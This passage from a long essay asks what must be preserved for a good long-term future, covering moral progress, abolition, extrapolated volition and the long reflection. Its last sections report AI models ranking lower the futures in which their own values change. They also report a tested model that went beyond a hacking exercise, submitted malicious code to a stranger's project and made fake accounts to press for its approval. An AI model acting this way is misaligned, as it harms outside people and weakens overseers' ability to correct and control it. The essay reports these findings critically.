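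If people could no longer reason about their values, they would be stuck with whatever feelings they had and lose what Jonas called responsibility. Extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer, would have no reasoning to extrapolate. The capacity might regrow, since on Kitcher's account it first grew from little more than limited altruism and the need to live together. But that took tens of thousands of years, so the capacity to reason about values passes the test unless successors have a very long time to redevelop it.

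### New kinds of good

Reasoning can help people choose between options, but someone has to think of the options first. Nielsen (2026), in *The Unimagined Good*, argues that people who want to do good focus too much on choosing the best existing option, such as a charity from a recommended list. People can also invent new options. For example, before someone came up with turning the other cheek, injured people could take revenge, hold back grudgingly or submit, but they hadn't thought of responding with deliberate generosity.

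Nielsen's most detailed example is giving a kidney to a stranger. Surgeons first transplanted a kidney successfully in 1954, between identical twins. A few people soon suggested donating to strangers, but the recipient's body would usually have rejected the organ. Drugs reduced the risk of rejection from the 1960s onwards, yet a 1971 paper described the idea as "impulsive, suspect, and repugnant". In 1998, an American nurse named Joyce Roush heard about an easier operation and told the surgeon who had pioneered it that she wanted to give a kidney to a stranger. He was surprised, because every donor he had met was giving to a relative or friend. She had the operation in September 1999, and her kidney went to a 13-year-old boy. More than fifty people then called the hospital to volunteer.

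In 2003, a businessman named Zell Kravinsky also donated a kidney to a stranger. A donor's risk of dying was about 1 in 4,000, so he thought that refusing to donate meant valuing your own life at 4,000 times a stranger's. This exaggerates a little, because a patient who doesn't get your kidney may survive on dialysis or get someone else's. If your kidney raised the patient's chance of survival by 25 percentage points, the ratio would be 1,000 to 1, which is still hard to defend. Kravinsky's wife was furious with him. Nielsen finds the argument troubling, but admits to being too scared to donate and to having mostly avoided thinking about it.

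Several thousand people have now made such donations. The technology made them possible, but the surgeon's surprise suggests that someone also had to see the operation as a way of helping a stranger. Nielsen thinks such ideas often come from long contact with a moral problem. Roush's job was to ask bereaved families about organ donation, and she had been present at more than a thousand deaths.

Several people had this idea, which matters for the removal test. Another American had anonymously given a kidney to a stranger about a month before Roush did, and Roush reached the idea independently. That suggests moral inventions can return quickly when people face the right problem and have a new way of dealing with it. Whether the *ability* to invent would return is less clear, but it may not be a separate part, since it is hard to picture people who can question any of their values but can never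 think of a new one. Nielsen and Kitcher also disagree less than they first appear to. Kitcher denies that ethics advances through sudden insights, but Nielsen uses individual pioneers as shorthand for a process that may involve many people and several cultures.

### What a record can keep

New ideas are easier to keep if someone writes them down. Hammurabi, who ruled Babylon more than 2,000 years before Gregory of Nyssa, had 282 legal provisions carved on a stone pillar, along with a statement that the gods had chosen him so "that the strong might not oppress the weak". Nielsen sees this as an early, forceful version of the idea that rulers must earn their power by protecting the powerless.

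Archaeologists dug up the pillar in 1901. By then, the idea had circulated without it for thousands of years, in scripture and political speeches, because people repeated it and held rulers to it. The pillar also preserved a law that set the death penalty for sheltering a runaway slave. A record stores good and bad ideas equally well, so readers need something besides the record to tell them apart.

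If the whole record vanished, people could write some of it down again from memory, and their children would still feel sympathy and argue about fairness. But they would lose much evidence about what has gone wrong before, and might have to suffer terribly to learn it again. The record therefore seems more like something that speeds up regrowth than an essential part of the seed. It would matter far more to a successor that had no living humans to learn from.

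### Water fleas and strangers

The remaining candidate is the set of conditions in which people can act on good ideas. In their 2018 book *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell explain why these conditions matter with the example of water fleas. Some species grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemicals from predators while developing. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so a flea in safe water does better without it.

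Buchanan and Powell think that hostility to outsiders works in a similar way. For early humans, strangers could bring violence, disease or competition for scarce food, but they could also be trading partners, allies or spouses. Selection would therefore have favoured people who could become more or less open depending on the signs of danger around them. Buchanan and Powell compare this capacity to a dial. When people grow up with many signs of threat, their moral concern tends to shrink to their own group, while growing up in safety allows it to widen but doesn't guarantee that it will.

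Some of the evidence comes from experiments with the "ultimatum game", in which one player proposes how to share money with a stranger and both get nothing if the stranger refuses. People from societies with developed markets tend to treat the stranger much more fairly than people from societies without them. Buchanan and Powell also point out that racism and xenophobia tend to rise during severe economic downturns. These are correlations, and market societies differ from others in many ways, but they count against the idea that evolution has fixed how far human concern can extend.

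The paper calls wide moral concern a "luxury good", because it will probably become widespread and stable only where people are fairly safe and prosperous. The paper adds that this concern needs other conditions, such as literacy, free expression and a government that responds to public opinion. It describes the campaign for better treatment of animals as especially encouraging, because animals can't campaign for themselves.

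Sauer (2019) objects that this concedes too much to pessimists about human nature. If concern widens only in comfortable conditions, the people who need it most will be the least likely to receive it. *Evolutionary Foundations for a Theory of Moral Progress* (2019) criticises Buchanan and Powell for assuming that wider concern is an improvement. Someone who thinks our duties come from particular relationships, as a defender of the lineage account might, could see some of the widening as a mistake. But that is hard to say of the abolition of slavery, which is also the moral change that historians have studied most closely.

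### Fourteen hundred years

In 379, Gregory, the bishop of Nyssa in what is now Turkey, preached a sermon containing the first known outright condemnation of slavery. He argued that human beings are made in God's image, and that since even God doesn't enslave them, anyone who does is claiming more power than God. He had also seen people live differently, because his older sister Macrina had persuaded their mother to give up her rank and live with her servants and slaves as equals.

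Almost everyone ignored him. A generation later, Augustine, who had far more influence, still treated slavery as a consequence of sin and part of the divine order. The British campaign against the slave trade began in 1787, about 1,400 years after the sermon. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in the colonies.

During those centuries, people already had most of the ideas they needed. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown noted in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours that late Roman and medieval lawyers had considered slavery contrary to nature. European thinkers also had a theory of natural rights for hundreds of years before anyone used it much to defend enslaved Africans. Enslaved people themselves ran away and rebelled, although their owners might cut off an arm or an ear for it.

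Even being enslaved didn't always turn people against slavery. Brown describes some princes from what is now Nigeria who traded in slaves until they were captured and shipped to the Americas. After they got home, they went back to slave trading. They seem to have objected only to the enslavement of princes.

Brown thinks this gap between knowing and acting is normal. He says he is "wholly aware" of the ethical case against eating meat and eats a lot of it anyway. So we should expect people to tolerate something they could see is wrong, but we need to explain why some of them eventually organise to stop it.

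The Society of Friends, or Quakers, was the first community to oppose slavery consistently. Some of them decided that slavery conflicted with their commitments to peace, simplicity and humility. Quakers had no priests who could declare this view unorthodox, so the dissenters could keep arguing for it, and did for most of a century. Many of them lived in places such as Pennsylvania, where people could see slavery but the economy didn't depend on it. Slaves made up perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of the population in most of the northern colonies. By the 1770s, Quakers there were telling slave-owners that they could no longer be members.

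Barbados also had many Quakers in the late seventeenth century, and a few of them questioned slavery. But the island's economy depended on sugar that slaves produced, and the critics were quickly silenced.

| | Nyssa, 379 | Quakers in Barbados, late 1600s | Quakers in Pennsylvania, 1770s |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sympathy and reason** | Present | Present | Present |
| **Someone who condemned slavery** | Gregory | A few dissenters | A large part of the community |
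| **Record to draw on** | The Bible | The Bible | The Bible and a century of Quaker argument |
| **Room for dissent** | Gregory could preach, but found no organised support | Very little | A great deal |
| **Dependence on slavery** | Slavery was normal | Very high | Low |
| **Result** | Almost nobody acted | No significant movement | The community banned slave-owning, and some members began to campaign |

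Quakers in Barbados and Pennsylvania had much the same beliefs, which suggests that their conditions explain much of why they diverged over slavery. But the comparison only partly supports Buchanan and Powell's theory. Slave-owners in Barbados probably felt less safe than Pennsylvanians, as the theory would predict, but they also had much more to lose from ending slavery. People may need to feel safe and also be able to bear what they would lose by changing their minds.

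The long delay also shows why a missing part must regrow before a society's values are locked in. With the 0.1 per cent yearly risk of lock-in from the earlier example, a society would have about a 75 per cent chance of making its values permanent within 1,400 years, and those values would probably have included an acceptance of slavery.

### Would abolition have come anyway?

If the abolition of slavery was always likely, ordinary human feelings and economic growth might be able to restore a lost moral gain, but if it was a fluke, the seed of goodness has to contain much more than these.

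The best-known argument that abolition was likely comes from Eric Williams. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that profits from slavery helped start Britain's Industrial Revolution, and that industrialists turned against slavery when it no longer served them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still thriving when Parliament acted, and his title suggests that Britain damaged its own economy on purpose.

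Most historians of the subject now reject the simple version of Williams's argument. Brown knows of no slave-owners in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable, and Parliament had to compensate British owners heavily in 1833. He also doubts that later technology would have ended slavery. Slaves have worked as soldiers, servants and officials as well as in fields, and owners have very often used them for sex.

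In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill relies on Drescher and Brown to argue that moral progress is much less inevitable than people think. Drescher's evidence doesn't prove that by itself, because it removes one reason for expecting abolition but leaves others, such as the spread of democracy. Brown goes further and says that nobody in 1750 had good grounds for predicting what happened. Wyman-McCarthy (2023) writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that most Britons who thought about the slave trade at all would have seen it as permanent, and that no one could have foreseen how fast the campaign against it would spread.

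Brown thinks the luckiest step came at the beginning, when scattered objections to slavery became a movement. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker in Philadelphia, noticed that American colonists were appealing to natural rights in their quarrel with Parliament, and asked why those rights didn't apply to slaves. Writers in Britain called the colonists hypocrites for demanding liberty while owning people, and the colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves. Few people on either side wanted to free anyone, but by blaming each other they made slavery, long accepted as a fact of life, seem like a wrong that someone was responsible for.

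Opposing slavery could then show that you were virtuous. Revolution 250 Podcast's *Moral Capital*, an episode about Brown's book of that name, presents abolition partly as a way for Britons to restore their moral standing after the American Revolution. It was also an easy way, since there was hardly any slavery in Britain itself and someone in Nottingham could sign a petition without giving anything up.

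Brown thinks some kind of success became far more likely once the movement existed. Campaigners kept at it for fifty years, until the reforms of 1832, made for other reasons, happened to bring in a Parliament more open to them. Brown also mentions that a movement might have started without the Quakers' help. Evangelical Christians were growing frustrated with planters who wouldn't let them preach to slaves, and might eventually have turned against slavery themselves.

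The dispute may never end, because Brown himself says that the claim can't be proved or disproved. The strongest remaining argument against him is that organised abolitionism and the Industrial Revolution began in the same country at about the same time. He accepts that historians still have work to do on the connection, but he flatly rejects the idea that people's values improve as they get richer, because the wealthiest countries in eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. That is a problem for anyone who thinks prosperity is enough, but not for Buchanan and Powell, who treat it as only one of several necessary conditions.

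He also thinks the causes partly ran the other way. Opposition to whipping slaves helped turn people against whipping sailors, and campaigners for women's rights learned a great deal from the antislavery movement. If so, one moral gain can become part of the seed for the next, and losing abolition early on might have meant losing many later gains too.

People in every century had feelings and could reason, so we can tell from this history that those capacities weren't enough, but not whether a good future needs them. Moral imagination wasn't enough either, since Gregory had it, and neither was a written record, since people kept his sermon. Dissenters later gained places to gather, enough safety to hold views their neighbours thought wrong, printing presses, literate readers and a government they could put pressure on. A new regime could remove these more quickly than the other candidates,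 and they would probably take the longest to rebuild against its wishes.

### The same traits produce cruelty

Each of these candidates has also helped people to do terrible things. Sympathy may have evolved as part of loyalty to one's own side in a fight. Buchanan and Powell cite studies in which oxytocin, a chemical that affects empathy, made people more generous to their own group but less open to others, especially when groups were competing. Aristotle used reason to argue that some people are slaves by nature. People use imagination to invent new crimes as well as new kindnesses, and Nielsen quotes Hannah Arendt's warning that once someone has committed a new kind of crime, others are more likely to repeat it. Churches that preserved the Gospels owned slaves for centuries.

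Brown says that we are sometimes "cruel in our kindness". Even abolition did both good and harm. In the late nineteenth century, European governments justified conquering much of Africa partly by saying they were stamping out slavery there.

So the seed may be a balance between parts. A car with both an engine and brakes can still crash if the engine is too powerful for the brakes. Similarly, loyalty might be safe only among people who are also curious about strangers, and moral imagination only among people free to criticise what it produces. The removal test can't detect this because it removes whole parts and never changes their proportions. A balance would also be harder to preserve because it can't be stored.

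This objection doesn't apply equally to every candidate, since no mixture of the other five would make up for a world in which nobody felt anything. The objection is also too vague to guide anyone until its defenders say which proportions matter. One plausible answer is that people who hold a moral view shouldn't have much more power than those their mistakes would harm, or than others who could speak up for those harmed.

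An example from Nazi Germany supports this answer. According to Buchanan and Powell, a manual instructed schoolteachers to teach the Golden Rule, that you should treat others as you would want them to treat you, but to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades". The children could feel sympathy and follow an argument, and they had books, schools and a good moral rule. But nobody in the classroom could safely tell the teacher that the rule also applied to Jews.

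## Is it better to preserve a process of reflection than a set of values?

Defenders of the process account see the problem of that German classroom on a larger scale. Every past generation has held some values that its descendants found appalling, so these defenders would rather pass on the means of correcting values than any particular set of values. They disagree about who should do the correcting, and how.

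### An AI that works out what we would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that, rather than on what people ask for now.

The AI starts with what people want and corrects for their mistakes. Someone who asks the way to a restaurant that closed last year wants dinner, so the AI would direct them to another one. It works out what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", and were more like the people we wish we were. If a man wants revenge on his brother but also wishes he were less vengeful, the AI would take the second wish into account. It also imagines that people "had grown up farther together", with much more time to hear one another's reasons.

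The AI then acts where the resulting wishes agree. The strength and clarity of a wish count as well as the number of people who hold it, so Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent. Under this definition, the AI should also extrapolate people's wishes in whatever way they would wish it to. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky adds that the builders shouldn't give the AI their own values. Instead, it would survey the values that humans might settle on after reflection, then replace its own code with whatever had the most coherent support among them.

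But people might never agree on much, even after reflection. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random pattern in a simple simulation could die out. If you taught the hunter-gatherer everything the computer scientist knows, you might get a second computer scientist instead of a wiser hunter-gatherer. So people's values after learning more may depend on what they learn and who teaches them.

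*Societal and technological progress* (2025) criticises the assumption that people have a "true and deep" set of values to be discovered. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing has a single coherent endpoint either, and aims for a messier world in which many agents pursue many human goals. Yudkowsky's definition partly allows for this, because an AI that found little agreement would do very little. That would be disappointing but not tyrannical, although someone else would have to deal with other dangers, such as rival AI systems.

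Agreement doesn't make the result good, either. Dale and Saad doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI, and point out that some humans are sadists. Learning more would change a sadist's preferences only if they rested on a mistake.

The answer would also be hard to check. If the AI reported that we would all give up music after a million years of thought, we would have to take its word. The proposal is "volitional all the way down" (*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, 2026), so if the AI concluded that a wiser humanity would approve of some kindly deception, it would deceive us. The paper therefore recommends a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no wish, however idealised, can override.

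### Thinking first and choosing later

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord would leave the thinking to people. In their "long reflection", humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe, then debates what makes a good life and a good society before making any choice it can't undo.

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) presents this as one version of viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians choose a destination in advance, and most of their past choices now look dystopian. Other reformers solve the most urgent problems one at a time, but this approach doesn't help them decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom. MacAskill compares viatopia to a good education, which helps teenagers even if they have no idea what they want to do with their lives. Similarly,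 a society will benefit from wealth, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war, whatever its members want.

Waiting would cost surprisingly little in itself. Christiano estimates that each year's delay in settling space loses about a billionth of the future's value, so a thousand years of thought would cost about a millionth. The real danger is that something goes wrong in the meantime. Suppose a reflection lasting *T* years would raise the value of the future from *v*₀ to *v*₁, but would add a risk *r* each year of losing everything. It is worth having if

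*v*₁ × (1 − *r*)^*T* > *v*₀

The table shows the highest yearly risk worth accepting, starting from MacAskill's illustrative figure of a future one-tenth as good as the best.

| Value after reflection (0.1 before) | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.095% | 0.0095% | 0.00095% |
| 0.2 | 0.69% | 0.069% | 0.0069% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.16% | 0.016% |

With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, a thousand-year reflection would be worthwhile if it made the future five times as good, but not if it only doubled its value. The long reflection therefore has to begin by reducing that risk.

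In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares (2022) asks what a small group should do if it has to take drastic action to stop anyone from destroying the world with AI. He would prefer competent worldwide cooperation but doesn't expect to see it. He thinks the group should make the world safe, then leave the question of how to shape the future to a healthy process that allows for moral growth. He thinks it would be a mistake for the group to fix its own values permanently, just as it would have been for the Romans to fix theirs. He sees no value in delay for its own sake, so he would keep the reflection as short as possible, and he thinks AI systems or digital copies of people could do much of the thinking.

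In the comments, Haydn Belfield called it dangerous to plan for drastic action by a small group. He thought governments might reach an agreement first, since they have sometimes negotiated arms-control treaties in less than five years.

### Is there one place to end up?

Soares also thinks that if the group does its job properly, it shouldn't matter who is in it, because careful people should reach the same conclusions from many starting points. He guesses that an AI extrapolating only his own wishes would find that he wanted it to consult everyone else's.

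One commenter called the idea of a single destination "literally false". There are many ways to extend human values beyond familiar cases, and they diverge like Alexander's train lines, which share a track only for the first few stops. None of these ways is neutral, so whoever picks the method of reflection still influences the future. The commenter thought this was fine as long as people admitted it.

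Another commenter defended Soares by comparing morality to chess. Two people may disagree about the rules of chess because one of them is mistaken, and the same could be true of morality. Catholics and utilitarians want very different worlds, but if Catholicism is false, Catholics who learned enough would stop believing it. After reflection, people would probably agree about slavery, but they wouldn't have to agree about chocolate and vanilla, because the universe has plenty of room for people to live in different ways.

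The critic replied that you can settle an argument about chess by looking up the rules, but you could learn every fact about fish and still not know how much to care about their suffering. This seems right, and the question of fish matters more than ice cream because a civilisation could farm fish in enormous numbers. A third commenter suggested that people who found every extreme repugnant might at least agree to avoid them. That would be a kind of convergence, although a total utilitarian would consider it a terrible waste.

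Soares also relies on the claim that "Moral progress is real, and important." The philosopher Michael Huemer goes further and argues that centuries of movement towards one moral outlook are evidence of objective moral truth. In *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue, one character objects that neckties have also become much more common, so by the same reasoning they would be the objectively correct fashion. The other asks whether it would be better evidence if a dozen civilisations had adopted them independently, and the first replies that a dozen have adopted them. They hardly did so independently, though, because people in much of the world copied richer and more powerful countries. Moral views can spread in the same way, so their spread is weak evidence that anyone reasoned their way to them.

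If reflection could lead to many different sets of values, it matters a great deal who takes part, which strengthens Wei Dai's case for including all of humanity.

### Letting machines compete while people think

Christiano wants to stop people from adopting beliefs just because those beliefs win. He distinguishes *deliberation*, in which people learn, argue and work out what they want, from *competition*, in which they make money, run campaigns and fight wars. He expects AI to speed up competition so much that it could derail deliberation.

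Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals. They could agree to stop competing until they have decided what they want, but then neither could build anything that might give them an advantage later, which is a lot to ask. Christiano would rather "decouple" competition from reflection. Alice and Bob would each have an aligned AI that made money for them and kept them safe while they thought in peace. Once they knew what they wanted, they would tell their AIs how to use what they had gained. Christiano imagines that many people would go on living recognisable lives during this time, raising children and changing slowly, because that is the kind of moral change we know best and have most reason to trust.

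He admits that persuasion doesn't fit neatly on either side. Alice and Bob need to talk, because each knows things the other doesn't, but either could use the conversation to manipulate the other. If they separated, they would be safe from manipulation but would learn nothing from each other.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) suggests a way to distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation. If a chatbot changes a voter's mind through what Jürgen Habermas called "the unforced force of the better argument", the change may be legitimate and even desirable, but if it leaves out important information or points of view, it has manipulated the voter. This test suits the process account because it depends on how a person's view changed rather than which view they ended up with, though someone still has to decide which information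 was important.

Another difficulty is that one side may win while both are still thinking. Before Alice and Bob knew who would be stronger, both would gladly have promised to treat each other well. Once they know, the winner has little reason to make that promise. Christiano therefore suggests a minimal early agreement, such as a promise to eventually share resources in the way they would have agreed to if they had never learned who won.

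### What if competition keeps thinking honest?

Wei Dai objected that deliberation may have worked well so far only because of competition. Modern standards of evidence and argument came from the European Enlightenment. They spread largely because Europeans conquered other people, or because other people adopted them to avoid conquest or to live as well as Europeans did. Without that pressure, Dai thinks, standards could drift as fashions do, since people hold beliefs, as they wear clothes, partly for what they signal to others. Dai added that new technology, such as cable news and social media, can also damage standards without anyone intending it. People Dai knew well had become certain that Donald Trump's opponents had stolen an election, and Dai couldn't talk them out of it.

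Christiano had already accepted part of this. Today, a community that keeps making mistakes about basic facts tends to lose out to others. If AI systems kept everyone equally safe, such a community could go on making those mistakes for ever, and the only remedy would be to wait for its members to recognise them. But Christiano saw little evidence that societies decline permanently in this way. He guessed that bad deliberation would lose about 20 per cent of the future's potential value, half of it through mistakes that the wisest people alive could already avoid. Dai thought the loss could easily exceed 50 per cent.

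Another reader asked why people would still bother to argue. Much of what they say now helps them look clever or loyal, which wins them status, careers and allies. If AI assistants competed for these things on their behalf, that motive might disappear, and nobody knows what would replace it.

Dai's history explains how good standards spread, but not how people found them or what makes them good. Competition can also ruin deliberation, as the Quakers of Barbados found when their doubts about slavery threatened sugar profits. Its effect seems to depend largely on what people compete for. Scientists compete fiercely for credit, but they can earn it by finding mistakes in other people's work. Christiano similarly thinks countries could compete to be good places to live. Still, Dai's objection shows that peace and quiet wouldn't be enough for a long reflection, which would need some other way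 to expose bad thinking.

### Old birds and poultry-keepers

Under all of these plans, some people set the terms on which later people will think. C. S. Lewis, the Christian writer, warned against this in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that whenever humanity gains power over nature, some people gain power over others, and earlier generations gain power over later ones. He thought one generation would eventually be able to make its descendants whatever it pleased, and that a small minority of that generation would decide. Lewis called this minority the "conditioners" and predicted "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions". Later generations might have wonderful machines, but the conditioners would already have decided how people would use them.

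Lewis had no objection to moral teaching. He believed in an objective moral law, which he called the *Tao*, and thought it bound teachers as much as pupils. He compared a Roman father who believes it is noble to die for one's country, and teaches his son so, to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. A father who doesn't believe it, but teaches it because his son's belief would be useful, is more like a poultry-keeper, who raises young birds "for purposes of which the birds know nothing".

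Carlsmith, who has written an essay on C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, sees a clear resemblance between Lewis's conditioners and the programmers who would set up extrapolated volition. The programmers wouldn't choose the future's values directly, but they would still give the people alive at one moment a huge influence over everyone who came later.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that Lewis defines tyranny too broadly. Suppose you can create either Alice, who would love paperclips, or Bob, who would love joy, and you choose Bob. You haven't forced anyone to change, and Bob is glad to exist. He is also as free as anyone else, because everyone's values have causes, and he isn't less free because one of those causes was a person. Leaving the choice to chance wouldn't obviously be better, since unguided nature also produced smallpox.

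But Carlsmith agrees that a dictator who filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself might well be a tyrant. People also often influence minds that already exist. A small child has no settled values, so parents who teach her to share can't just be helping her find out what she already wanted. Carlsmith thinks adults are still partly unformed too. If so, there may be no fact about what such a person would want until someone decides how to teach them, which is a problem for extrapolated volition.

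We can still distinguish better and worse ways of influencing people. Carlsmith is happy for others to try to change his mind with thought experiments, but not by rewiring his brain. It matters whether people consent, understand what they are agreeing to and can leave. He thinks these limits on influence would apply even if Lewis's moral law existed, just as Christians can believe their religion is true without endorsing inquisitions.

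Another way to avoid ruling later generations is to let them undo what earlier ones decided. In *how to make the future better*, MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every law naturally expires after 19 years. Governments set up Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. They started negotiating permanent terms after five years, and those terms took effect four years later. MacAskill thinks the approach especially suits decisions about AI systems' rights and the use of resources in space. He adds that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years, which would make sense if much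 of the thinking happened at computer speed.

Jefferson's rule is awkward, though, because it must outlast every law it ends. A generation that could repeal the rule could make its own laws permanent.

### Good by whose standard?

Preserving a process of reflection also requires keeping something fixed. Anyone who calls one way of reflecting better than another must be using some standard, perhaps honesty or whether everyone can take part. If that standard is itself a value, preserving the process may just mean preserving a shorter list of values.

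People could try to choose the standard by reflecting on it, but they would first need a way of reflecting. Yudkowsky's definition has the same difficulty. The AI is supposed to extrapolate our wishes as we would want it to, but it needs some method before it can find out which method we would prefer. Two different methods might each conclude that we would prefer it to the other.

Defenders of the process account can reply that people often agree on a fair procedure while disagreeing about the outcome. Two children who both want the bigger piece of cake can agree that one will cut and the other will choose. Catholics and atheists can accept the same courts. Alice and Bob have selfish reasons to agree on fair terms while neither knows who will be stronger. The process account then still rests on values, but on fewer of them, and people with very different aims can share them.

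Even so, agreement can't be what makes a procedure fair. Yudkowsky imagines five people who find a pie in the woods. One of them, Dennis, says it would be fair for him to get the whole pie. When the others want to divide it equally, he insists on dictating how they divide it. Yudkowsky thinks Dennis is entitled to a fifth whatever he says, and that nobody has to give in just because he keeps demanding more. So the others are relying on a substantial moral claim, that people count equally, which slave-owners would have rejected for most of history.

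The reply is weakest when a fair procedure leads to a monstrous outcome. If nearly everyone in a society has come to think that evil is good, no method of adding up their preferences will produce a good result. A commenter called quinn told Soares that keeping the future free also keeps torture possible. Quinn dreads a demon offering a button that would end all suffering but permanently fix quinn's own opinions about what makes life go well.

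Suppose that pressing the button leads to a future worth 0.1, while leaving the future open gives a 90 per cent chance of one worth 0.5 and a 10 per cent chance of one full of torture. Pressing is then better if the torture future is worth less than −3.5. MacAskill tentatively holds that bads deserve four to ten times as much weight as goods, which would put a universe devoted to suffering below that threshold. But if the chance of torture is only 1 per cent, pressing is better only if the torture future is worth less than −39.5.

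One could also treat a monstrous result as proof that the process went wrong, much as a mathematician who seems to have proved that 1 equals 2 looks for the mistake. This is often sensible, because a result is most likely to be monstrous when its victims had no say. But it means judging the process partly by its results, as the value account recommends, and makes it easy to reject conclusions that are merely unfamiliar. Most people who heard Gregory of Nyssa's sermon would probably have thought a world without slaves absurd.

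The remaining option is to put a few results off limits, even if the process of reflection leads to them. The floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* can't do this by itself, because the paper justifies these as things that help with almost any goal, including monstrous ones. An honest, well-run state can publish cruel laws and enforce them consistently. MacAskill's list of things that benefit any society has the same weakness. Anyone who wants to rule out torture has to rely on the belief that torture is wrong and protect that belief from reflection.

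How much to protect in this way depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A permanent ban on torture would do very little harm even if someone eventually found a good argument for an exception, whereas a permanent ban on altering human nature could rule out most of the best futures, including some that nobody has imagined yet. So the most suitable values to fix are prohibitions that leave nearly everything else open, especially those that protect beings who would have no say in the procedure.

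## Do present AI systems carry human values well enough to inherit them?

A ban on cruelty works only if whoever is in charge understands it and keeps obeying it. If we could rely on AI systems to do that, they would carry much of the seed of goodness themselves, and it would matter less whether humans stayed in control. Some people think present systems already come close, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Barnett expects even unaligned AI systems to pick up many of our moral concepts this way.

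But human writing also includes defences of slavery, and a system that can explain a value doesn't have to live by it. We therefore need to ask separately whether AI systems represent human values, whether they act on them, and whether they would keep them after more training or among other AI systems. The experiments so far suggest that present models know our values far better than they follow them. (None of these experiments can tell us whether the models feel anything, and conscious experience may be the hardest part of the seed to replace.)

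### Do AI models have values?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have values of their own or only repeat scattered opinions from their training data. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. A model choosing at random would have circular preferences, such as tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, in a quarter of all sets of three options. The largest models had them in less than 1 per cent. On open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models picked the option they ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

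Some of the preferences were reassuring, such as larger models' general preference against outcomes in which they gained power by force. But the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed to treat one Japanese life as worth about ten American lives, and they ranked the model's own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If someone asked GPT-4o directly whether it favours one country's people, its answer might still be no.

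The figure of ten lives depends heavily on the method of calculation, however. The researchers fitted the model's choices to a curve on which the value of *N* lives from a given country is

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *a* measures how strongly the number of lives affects the model's preferences, and *b* measures how much they favour that country. If *a* is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between their lives is e^(*d*/*a*), where *d* is the difference in *b*. If *d* is 0.23, the rate is about 1.3 to 1 when *a* is 1, but about 10 to 1 when *a* is 0.1. So a model with a slight preference between countries will seem to value some people ten times as much as others if the number of lives has little effect on its preferences. Ignoring numbers would still be a serious fault, but a different one from national prejudice.

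The models also had to answer "A" or "B", so they couldn't call two outcomes equally good, although asking each question in both orders partly corrects for this. Other researchers doubt that surveys like this measure anything stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers about cultural values changed a lot when the same questions were asked in a different format.

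Consistent preferences aren't necessarily good ones, since a bigot's preferences can be consistent too. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' preferences were more alike, but they suspect this is because companies train their models on much the same text. If so, the similarity is little evidence that the models are converging on moral truth, as optimists hope.

Defenders of the process account may worry more that larger models gave lower rankings than smaller models did to futures in which their own preferences had changed. This doesn't show that present models resist retraining, but a successor that strongly disliked changing its mind would be a bad guardian of moral progress, even if its current values were quite good. For now, developers can change what models prefer. Mazeika and colleagues retrained one to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its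 political bias fell even in situations that the training hadn't covered.

### Knowing a rule and following it

Companies also try to give their models good values. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, whose essays on value and power came up earlier, led the writing of the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the text directly in training, for example to rank the model's answers. The constitution has a few absolute rules, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. Otherwise Anthropic prefers to explain its reasons, and hopes that Claude will understand them well enough to "construct any rules we might come up with itself".

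An incident six months later showed that a model can understand a rule and still break it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated company network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

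In the worst run, after the permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project maintained by a stranger and created fake accounts to press for its approval. The maintainer never accepted the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

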